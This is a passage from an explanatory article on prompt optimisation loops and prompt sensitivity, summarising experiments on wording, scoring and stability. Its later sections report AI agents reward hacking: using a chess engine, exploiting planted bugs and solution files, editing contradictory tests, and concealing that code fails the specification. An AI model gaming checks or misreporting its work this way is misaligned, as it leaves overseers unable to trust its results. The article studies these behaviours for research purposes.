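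Little of this applies to rewriting prompts. In those conversations the original instructions stay in the transcript, so the model can return to them and a reminder can repeat them. In a rewriting loop the new prompt replaces the old one. Once a rewrite drops the shop's rule about addresses, the optimizer model no longer sees that rule unless the program also shows it the starting prompt or a list of fixed requirements. The validation gate does act as a restoring force, but only on behaviour that affects the score. Nothing pushes other behaviour back towards the original, so each loss remains until someone notices it.

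The closest evidence on rewriting itself comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording settled into a cycle in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On English sentences, the average similarity between those versions ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means identical. The cycle persisted when the researchers varied the instructions or switched between models, and it also appeared when they asked for polishing or clarification instead of a paraphrase. So repeated rewriting does not by itself make a text drift without limit. But the models were told to keep the meaning, and they had no score to raise and no new information. An optimisation loop gives the optimizer model new failures to fix in every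 round, and GEPA's one-line prompt grew to most of a page this way.

Whether drift has a limit may matter less for prompts than for conversations. The shop's prompt has a handful of rules that the accuracy score ignores, so drift in those rules can continue only until all of them are gone. A developer needs a warning before then. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) measures drift as the share of previously solved examples that the new prompt gets wrong, and its optimiser stops if the risk passes 10 per cent. This catches regressions that an average would hide, but only on examples and requirements that the scorer covers.

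### Why a rewriting loop depends on its measurements

Nobody can yet reliably predict an edit's effect from its text. Liu and Chu's bound requires access to a model's hidden states, while an optimizer model normally has only the text. Even with that access, the bound limits the size of the change but doesn't give its direction. Results from similar edits are also a poor guide. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) links inserted phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" with a score about 0.28 lower on one small sample of arithmetic problems but only 0.02 lower on another.

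The loop therefore has to run each new prompt and rely on the score, because the optimizer model's reasons for a change can sound sensible even when the change doesn't work.

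## Experiments that reword a task without changing its meaning

A rewriting loop relies on scores, so it matters how much a score can change when only the wording does. Researchers test this by running the same model on the same task and examples with several prompts that ask for the same thing. Some experiments vary the layout, such as punctuation, spacing or the labels on multiple-choice options. Others paraphrase the instructions or the questions.

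The paraphrases have to keep the original meaning, so careful experimenters have people or other models check them. Experimenters also need to rule out randomness, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out for LLM judges. They therefore either set the model to pick its most likely token every time, or repeat each prompt and check that answers vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

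### How to measure sensitivity

Suppose the shop tries three wordings of its returns prompt on five old messages. The table shows model A's result on each message and the accuracy of model B, which gets the same three messages right under every wording.

| Wording | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | right | 80% | 60% |
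| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 40% | 60% |

The best-to-worst spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, which is 40 points for A and 0 for B. It depends only on the two most extreme wordings, and it tends to grow as the experimenter tries more wordings. The standard deviation uses every wording and is about 19 points for A.

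Wording can also change which model looks better. For example, model A can lead under wordings 1 and 2 while model B leads under wording 3. Researchers compare the rankings from two wordings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.

Accuracy and rank can hide changes in the answers to individual messages. Under both of the first two wordings, A scores 80 per cent, but it gets message 3 right only under the first and message 4 only under the second. The flip rate is the share of messages on which the answer changes. Compared with wording 1, A changes its answer on two of the five messages under wording 2 and on four under wording 3, so its average flip rate is 0.6.

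*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the result under the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. If wording 1 is the original, the two differ for A on messages 3 and 4, a mismatch rate of 40 per cent. Scoring A on the most common results would still give an accuracy of 80 per cent. The paper also reports the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording (20 per cent for A) and under at least one (100 per cent).

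A further measure, from Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), separates wordings that are bad in general from wordings that are bad for particular examples. It averages the gap between the best and worst result on each example. For A, four of the five messages vary, so the average gap is 80 points. The spread in overall accuracy is 40 points, so half of the variation cancels out in the overall figure. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models on 11 test datasets, 54 per cent cancelled out. A shop that found its best wording overall would still have many messages on which another wording did better.

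### What the experiments found

Prompt sensitivity became a well-known problem through two early studies, which Sadrieh summarises. FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues (2023), varied only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) instead paraphrased the instructions, evaluating 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that this changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Larger models of that generation did not seem less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues for the Llama 2 chat models, in which the standard deviation across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7B model and 15.6 for the 70B model.

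Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between them. More recently, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the right character, Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version but no less sensitive to the separator, with a gap of 40 points on a test of common-sense questions, against 29.1 for the smaller model.

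GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU. It scored 78.6 per cent with "@" between the examples and 33.0 with "?", not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This spread overstates the usual effect of changing the separator. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 across all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, which is still large for a change in punctuation, but a developer could remove most of the problem by avoiding the question mark. Telling the model which separator the prompt uses also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

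The evidence from medicine is weaker than the claims made for it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 medical exam questions, first replacing terms with synonyms and then changing the sentence structure. GPT-3.5 gave valid responses to 99.2 per cent of the original questions, 96.1 per cent of those with synonyms and 94.2 per cent of those with new sentence structures. The rates for the other four models fell by similar amounts. In one example, restructuring a question changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs.

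Alkaeed concludes that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice, but the table of results includes no measure of diagnostic accuracy, and a valid response can still be incorrect. The models are also old. Some of the rewording probably changed the meaning too, since one of Alkaeed's example substitutions replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

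It is even less certain that the prompts had the same meaning in an experiment on gene selection. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to be real findings. Each model gave nearly the same list when Riasat repeated a prompt ten times. Between two prompts that Riasat calls semantically equivalent, GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 of 20 genes, Gemini 3's shared only 3, and Claude's were identical.

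The two prompts set different goals. One tells the model to use both the size of the effect and the statistical evidence, while the other tells it to rank primarily by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Gemini's very different list may therefore have been the right response. Claude's identical lists do not show that it was reliable, either. On an almost identical version of the first prompt, its list shared no genes with the statistical reference ranking, whereas Gemini's matched it completely. Riasat's experiment does show that repeating one prompt cannot reveal how much the result depends on that prompt.

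Wording can also affect how much work a model does. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested instructions such as a request to consider several approaches, with four paraphrases of each, on three models that write code. Every paraphrase of that request made all three models reason more, while other text of the same length made almost no difference. The effect therefore came from the instruction's meaning, but its size depended on the wording. A concise version tripled the amount of reasoning, and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7.

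### Whether the scoring is to blame

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the model. If a rewording leads the shop's model to end with "We can accept this return" instead of "Answer: yes", the script marks a correct decision as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that such scoring errors explain much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported.

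They make the same argument about likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests. The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Those probabilities partly reflect how natural an option sounds after the prompt. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives some support for this. Under standard scoring, four large open models had gaps of 3.0 to 7.3 points between the English and Spanish versions of a science test, and the gaps shrank when the program scored several paraphrases of each option and used the best.

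Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. They scored the responses by the usual methods and then with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked whether each response matched the correct answer, given the question. The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

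A good rule-based scorer can do as well as the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, and switching to the judge barely changed the rank correlation (0.959 to 0.965).

The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for all seven models, but this includes three commercial models, and a ranking is easier to preserve when some models are well ahead of the others.

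For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27 per cent, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this figure was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues treat the 73 per cent as evidence that templates hardly matter. But since people did the grading, rigid answer matching cannot explain the changes on the remaining questions. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still depended on the template.

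Likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh scored the same trained models both by likelihood and by comparing the words of their written answers with the correct ones. For one version of Qwen3 8B, the average gap between the best and worst wording was 7 points by likelihood and 28 by word comparison. Hua and colleagues could object that word comparison is also rigid, because it penalises a correct answer phrased differently. But Sadrieh read samples of the output and found that the models answered in the expected format.

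Even when the scoring is at fault, the result can matter to a developer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions to four models in five formats, collecting 140,000 answers in total. The average gap between the best and worst formats was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4, and most of the difference came from answers that the scoring program could not read. When the prompt asked for JSON, a standard data format, Phi-4 usually began with the marks that set off a block of code, though the prompt had forbidden them. Only 2.8 per cent of its answers were readable, and 0.7 per cent were correct.

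Mehta's figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the program cut off every answer after 24 tokens. One of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer, which would rarely fit within that limit. But for the shop, a reply without a readable last line is a failure even if the decision is correct. Mehta suggests using the structured-output settings that many providers offer, which force the model to produce the required format, rather than relying on the prompt alone.

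Faghih and colleagues ran the best test of the objection. They had 13 models give free-form answers to two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. A model wrote the paraphrases, and a program discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, that both questions asked exactly the same thing. The grading allowed for different ways of writing a number, and the models always output their most likely token.

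Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, which fits what Hua and colleagues found. But the mismatch rate reached 23 per cent, and different wordings produced conflicting results on up to 47 per cent of the questions. With GPT-3.5 on a test of common misconceptions, taking the most common result across wordings raised accuracy by only half a point but changed the result for 16.5 per cent of the questions.

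On the factual questions, the mismatches in these figures include changes from a wrong answer to no answer, and imperfect paraphrases may explain some of the others. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original questions. If a few per cent of the paraphrases had lost a detail, that could explain part of the drop. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged. They also reworded the questions, much as different customers would, whereas Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around them. A developer who rewrites a prompt is also rewording instructions, so the human grades in *Flaw or Artifact?* are more direct evidence about prompt optimisation.

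The newest models in these two experiments are GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and results for later models differ from task to task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent with no system prompt and 98.6 per cent with either an expert persona or a strict answer format, but it made so few errors that its accuracy had little room to vary. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) avoids that limit by measuring models' priorities, for example by asking which of two things they would deal with first. Across 262 paraphrased prompts and four models, it found no statistically reliable change in how often the models made the choice it was tracking. An average rate can still hide changes on individual prompts, as model A's accuracy does.

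*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a legal classification task where about half of the correct answers were yes. The model answered yes 98.7 per cent of the time under a standard prompt with solved examples, and 45.5 per cent under a simpler one. The two prompts differ in more than layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, and GPT-5.4 did well with standard prompts on several other legal tasks. But a developer who had tried only the standard prompt would have badly underestimated the model on this task.

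More capable models aren't reliably less sensitive to wording either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a recorded attempt at a task and score it against a written instruction. Within each family, larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction. Turning on explicit reasoning reduced this sensitivity in GPT-5.1 but increased it in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

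Replacing a rigid script with an LLM judge adds another prompt, and the judge may be sensitive to its wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under both on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 7. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same problem on a large scale. Paraphrasing the judge's prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being judged, and the judge's verdicts varied more than human annotators' did.

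This only slightly weakens the argument of Hua and colleagues. Their judge only had to compare a response with a known correct answer, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge. The danger is greater when a judge has to rate quality without a correct answer to compare. In a rewriting loop, such a judge's prompt is part of the proxy score, so rewording the prompt can change which rewrite scores highest.

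### Training and selecting for stability

One way to reduce sensitivity is to ask the same thing in several wordings and combine the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* both report steadier results from this, but it multiplies the number of model calls every time the system is used. Two other remedies require the extra work before the system is deployed.

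Sadrieh trained models to respond alike across wordings, using several human-written versions of each training example. Ordinary training calculates how each version would change the model's parameters, then averages the changes. Sadrieh found that for 57 per cent of the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B, at least two versions pushed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the update's size. A method called Prompt-TIES is meant to prevent this cancellation. It drops the smallest fifth of the changes from each version. Then, for each parameter, it finds the direction with the greater total push and averages only the changes in that direction.

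Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of task. The main measure of stability is the variance of the score on a single example across wordings. It includes only examples that the model gets right under at least one wording, so a model can't appear stable by failing at everything. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary averaging of the same training data.

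| Model | Variance, ordinary averaging | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Average score, ordinary averaging | Average score, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.561 | 0.550 |

The variance roughly halved in the two small models, with little loss in average score. The two 8B models already had much lower variance, and Prompt-TIES helped one slightly and the other not at all. Sadrieh trained these two by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suspects that Prompt-TIES doesn't suit this kind of training. An older method, which penalises a model for giving different outputs to different wordings, did better on Llama 3.1 8B but had the highest variance of any method on both Qwen models.

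Wording still mattered after variance fell. The gap between the best and worst wording for Llama 3.2 1B only shrank from 33 points to 29. A model that varies less can also give the same wrong answer to every wording. Sadrieh looked at six examples on which an ordinarily trained model's answers had varied a great deal. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer across all wordings on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

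Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can choose a prompt that holds up under rewording. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) found that accurate prompts are not automatically stable. With Llama 3 70B, prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates. They also found, with MedGemma 4B, that answers that never flipped tended to be those where the model strongly preferred one option. This fits the theory that flips happen when two answers are nearly tied, but the correlation was weak (0.20) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

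They then added stability to a rewriting loop. For each prompt, a model writes paraphrases, and the program measures how often the answers change between the prompt and its paraphrases. The optimizer model sees the examples with unstable answers as well as those with wrong ones. The program then selects prompts by a combined score:

combined score = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared selection by the combined score with selection by accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks involving medical records. The combined score gave a lower flip rate in eight of the nine cases, but also lower accuracy in seven of the nine, by 0.6 to 10.6 points. On one task, Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate fell from 0.089 to 0.018, while its accuracy fell only from 68.0 to 65.3 per cent.

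The largest drop in flip rate came with the largest loss of accuracy. When Llama 4 Maverick judged whether a patient's chart supported a given request, its flip rate fell from 0.309 to 0.036, but its accuracy also fell, from 63.3 to 52.7 per cent. The combined score still rose from 0.16 to 0.25, so the loop worked as designed. But a prompt that made the model answer yes to every question in this yes-or-no task would have a flip rate of zero. A developer could guard against this by setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the most stable prompt above it.

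The experiment was small, with 50 examples and three runs for each combination. The loop also chose its prompts using the same fixed set of examples used to calculate the reported figures, so selection noise may have made both the accuracy and the flip rates look better than they were. Testing three paraphrases of every candidate also means each evaluation takes about four times as much compute.

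A low flip rate also can't show whether a prompt still matches what its author wanted, because the program compares each prompt only with paraphrases of itself. If a rewrite dropped the shop's rule about names and addresses, the paraphrases would lack it too, and the answers could still agree perfectly.

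## Experiments that reword a goal or a prohibition

Some experiments deliberately change an instruction by replacing the stated aim, adding a rule, or saying which of two requirements comes first. They then measure whether the model does what the prompt's author meant. A large change in behaviour may be what the author wanted, whereas in a paraphrase test every prompt asks for the same thing, so a change in the answers is a fault. For the shop, an experiment on priorities might add "If the policy text and an old decision disagree, follow the policy text", and count how often the model copies the old decision anyway.

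Most of these experiments use agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file system. Researchers say an agent cheats, or hacks, when it gets a good result by a route that the prompt's author ruled out or would obviously have ruled out. This reward hacking happens under a fixed prompt, but it matters for rewriting because an optimizer model can add, weaken or delete the sentences that these experiments vary.

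### One sentence in a chess task

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, tested the effect of changing one sentence in a prompt. An agent plays chess against an unnamed opponent, the program Stockfish, and has access to a chess engine on the same computer. Consulting the engine during the game counts as cheating. Both versions of the prompt begin by describing the task as an evaluation of the agent's ability to play chess. The original, from an earlier experiment by Dean Valentine, then gives the aim as measuring the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about measuring "your chess ability with other players".

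GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90 per cent of games under the original prompt and 15 per cent under the new one. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but even the smaller change is unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording made no difference, all six of Fable's cheating games would fall under the same prompt only about 2 per cent of the time.

The edit changed the goal as well as the wording, though the opponent and tools stayed the same. Phan and colleagues point out that no agent can beat a top chess engine through its own play, so the original sentence sets an impossible goal and leaves the agent unsure what to do. Its mention of algorithms may also suggest a contest between programs, in which using one would be fair. The new sentence removes the impossible goal and also makes outside help look out of place, so the experiment can't show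 which change mattered. The new sentence also makes the prompt less accurate, since the "other players" are still Stockfish.

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 and DeepSeek R1 often cheated against a chess engine by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

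Phan and colleagues also tried adding a prohibition without changing the goal. Their benchmark has ten categories of task, from mathematical research to protein design. Most of its prompts only imply that the agent should work honestly, for example by saying that an interviewer will assess its writing. They added either "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" or simply "Don't cheat!" The table shows the average cheating score over the ten categories, including one that measures how far the model shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

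| Model | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" | With "own work" reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

The same few words nearly eliminated cheating in one model and had little effect on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the "own work" reminder, mostly because its rate on one set of office tasks rose from 40 to 100 per cent. The averages also obscure tasks on which cheating stayed common. Fable, for example, still cheated on 60 per cent of the mathematical research tasks when told "Don't cheat!", down from 92 per cent. Phan and colleagues add that an explicit ban signals that somebody may be checking, so tests that include one may underestimate cheating under ordinary prompts.

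### Rules of increasing strictness

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) varied the strictness of the rules in three steps. Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus) played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. The researchers planted a bug in each game's code and a file containing the solution, and a program recorded whether a model used either one.

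At the first level, the prompt only asked the agent to win. The second added that it must follow the rules of the game, and the third explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. Roth and colleagues wrote three paraphrases for each level and picked one at random for each run, with ten runs for every combination of model, game and level. This keeps any single phrasing from deciding the result. The precaution is sensible because *In other words*, a five-day project, found that rephrasing alignment evaluations had noisy and inconsistent effects.

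All five models hacked less as the rules became stricter, but hacking continued even under the explicit ban. Pressure had much less effect, whether the prompts promised rewards and punishments or warned that the agent's existence depended on winning. Claude and Gemini even hacked less under higher pressure. Difficulty had a clearer effect than pressure, and most models hacked more often as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

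The hacking that remained under the ban is weaker evidence of defiance than it looks. In every prompt, the researchers also told the agent that it had access to the user's files and could use them without losing a turn, and they did not declare any file off limits in the ban. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided against using the bug because that "violates the game's rules", then began looking for where the program stored the secret word. It evidently treated some actions as forbidden, though probably not the same ones the researchers would have. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident.

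### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes it clearer what counts as cheating by building a contradiction into each task. It takes existing coding tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests, and alters the tests so that no program can satisfy both. An agent that passes all the tests must therefore have broken the specification, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate.

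The four prompts compared on short programming problems all forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The second left out the request to pass the tests. The third asked the agent to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, rather than shape its code to pass.

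GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the problems under the loosest prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the second prompt, which dropped the request to pass the tests. The agents could still see the tests and got feedback when they failed, so they hardly needed to be told that passing was the goal.

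The four prompts produced no statistically significant difference in performance on the original tasks, where the tests and the specification agree. A rewriting loop that scored prompts on those tasks could therefore shorten the strict version to the loose one without losing points, just as it could drop the shop's rule about addresses.

Wording had less effect on harder tasks drawn from real software projects. Replacing a strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 66 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55. Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect when an instruction let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

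Ozer and Nti used the same design to study newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026). They wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In the prompt, they told the agent to implement the specification, said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. They did not say what to do if these requirements conflicted. Each model completed 120 episodes, or separate attempts. The table's last two columns give shares of the cheating episodes, as coded by two LLM judges.

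| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% | 82% |

In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each turned down the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas about work, so their answers would not have predicted these results.

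Ozer and Nti then added a passage to the prompt, which began with the rule that if a test contradicts the specification, "the specification takes priority". No agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this passage, and in 279 of them the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the problem. Under the original prompt, the five models that cheated had done so in 88 per cent of the matching episodes.

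Ozer and Nti credit one sentence that states the priority, but the passage also tells the agent not to change its code to fit the test, and a second sentence says that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. Any one of these might have been enough. In *ImpossibleBench*, permission to stop and call a human worked for some models, so the statement about reporting a conflict may have mattered a good deal. Ozer and Nti added this condition after their planned experiment, at a colleague's suggestion, and they label it exploratory. The effect is far too large to be chance, but the passage describes the exact conflict that the agent is about to meet, and, as they point out, people who write prompts can't foresee every conflict.

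### Wording during training

A prompt can have the opposite effect in training from the one it has in ordinary use. In ordinary use, the model's weights are fixed and the prompt only influences which existing behaviours appear. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards outputs produced under a particular prompt and changes the weights to make such outputs more likely. The model can therefore learn to associate a behaviour with the prompt that accompanied it.

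In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also returns the file that checks its answer, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the check. The training reward depended mainly on whether the check passed, and the researchers separately measured whether the arithmetic was right. They first trained several models on about 15,600 worked answers from o4-mini, roughly 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating, and then used reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 per cent of the puzzles.

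One remedy Khalifa and colleagues tested is inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025. During training, the prompt includes a note that describes the loophole and says that using it will pass the test. After training, the developers remove the note. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the note in the prompt and almost never without it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheating depended on the prompt and had not become a general habit. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating under an ordinary prompt learns to cheat under ordinary prompts, while a model trained with the note learns to cheat when the note is present.

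Prohibitions in the training prompt reduced cheating but also sharply reduced correct solutions. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a mild and a strict ban on tampering, and both brought cheating below 20 per cent. But the share of puzzles the model really solved settled near 40 per cent with the mild ban and fell to zero with the strict one. Inoculation also reduced correct solutions early in training, though they partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before training began worked best, keeping cheating near zero and raising correct solutions to about 78 per cent. This comparison covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how larger models would react to the same bans.

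A developer who only rewrites prompts can't use inoculation, because it works by changing the model's weights. If the shop's prompt described a loophole in the accuracy score, the model might exploit it. The result suggests one reason why the same ban can work well on one model and badly on another. The models' developers trained them under different prompts and rewards, which the person writing the shop's prompt normally doesn't see.

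### Misreading or disregard

A model might cheat because it misreads an unclear prompt, or it might understand what the prompt's author wants and pursue the score anyway. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its investigations, between an ordinary mistake and a case where the model understood the conflict with its operator and went ahead. To tell them apart, its researchers consider the options the model had, how its behaviour changes in similar runs, and its written reasoning, which they treat with caution because it may not reflect how the model really decided. The distinction matters to prompt writers because a clearer prompt should correct a misreading but may not stop a model that already understands.

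The chess experiment can't settle the question because its new sentence both clarifies the purpose and removes the impossible goal that gave the agent a reason to cheat. The three levels of rules in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* come closer to settling it, because the goal stays the same while the rules get stricter. But that experiment never made the status of the files clear, so misreading could still explain some of the remaining hacking.

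Ozer and Nti's results support both explanations, depending on the model. Cheating disappeared under the longer prompt, which suggests that the original prompt was ambiguous. Kimi K3's behaviour also suggests this, since it usually explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, as a programmer might if they honestly thought that passing was the priority. Phan and colleagues similarly criticise *ImpossibleBench* on the grounds that inconsistent tests can lead agents to make repairs that they openly disclose.

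But ignorance of the conflict explains very little of the cheating, because both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the cheating episodes. This alone doesn't prove that the agent disregarded the author's wishes, since it could see that two requirements conflicted without knowing which one the author would choose. Concealment is harder to excuse, and in 82 per cent of its episodes Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict and then either said nothing about it or described its code as correct. The judges behind these figures were two language models whose verdicts no human checked, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also graded its own episodes.

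The words "Don't cheat!" don't explain what counts as cheating, so a model that responds to them must already have some idea. In the experiment that added them, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent, which suggests that it could already recognise most of the forbidden routes and that the reminder affected whether it took them. The reminder may also have made it more cautious in general. More direct evidence comes from a single protein-design episode, in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted work and then opened the file in its next step.

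Such a gap between reasoning and action might also be a habit. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes instilled by training rewards from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex should persist even when the prompt removes the reason for it. The complete change in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks is evidence against a fixed reflex there. A plain request for its own work made no difference to how Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved, which is at least consistent with a reflex.

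Misreading is least convincing as an explanation for cheating when the prompt is almost unambiguous. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to fit their code to it, yet o3 still cheated on a third of the problems. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues recommend restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero on the tasks from real software projects, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary versions. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from altering them, though an agent could still fit its code to the faulty test.

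## Experiments that remove parts of the rewriting method

In the experiments on goals and prohibitions, people wrote every version of the prompt, but a rewriting loop usually relies on written feedback. To test how much the feedback contributes, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment that removes or corrupts one part of a method and measures how much worse the result gets. If feedback works because it identifies real mistakes, a loop should produce worse prompts when the feedback is based on false answers or removed entirely.

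### Feedback based on wrong answers

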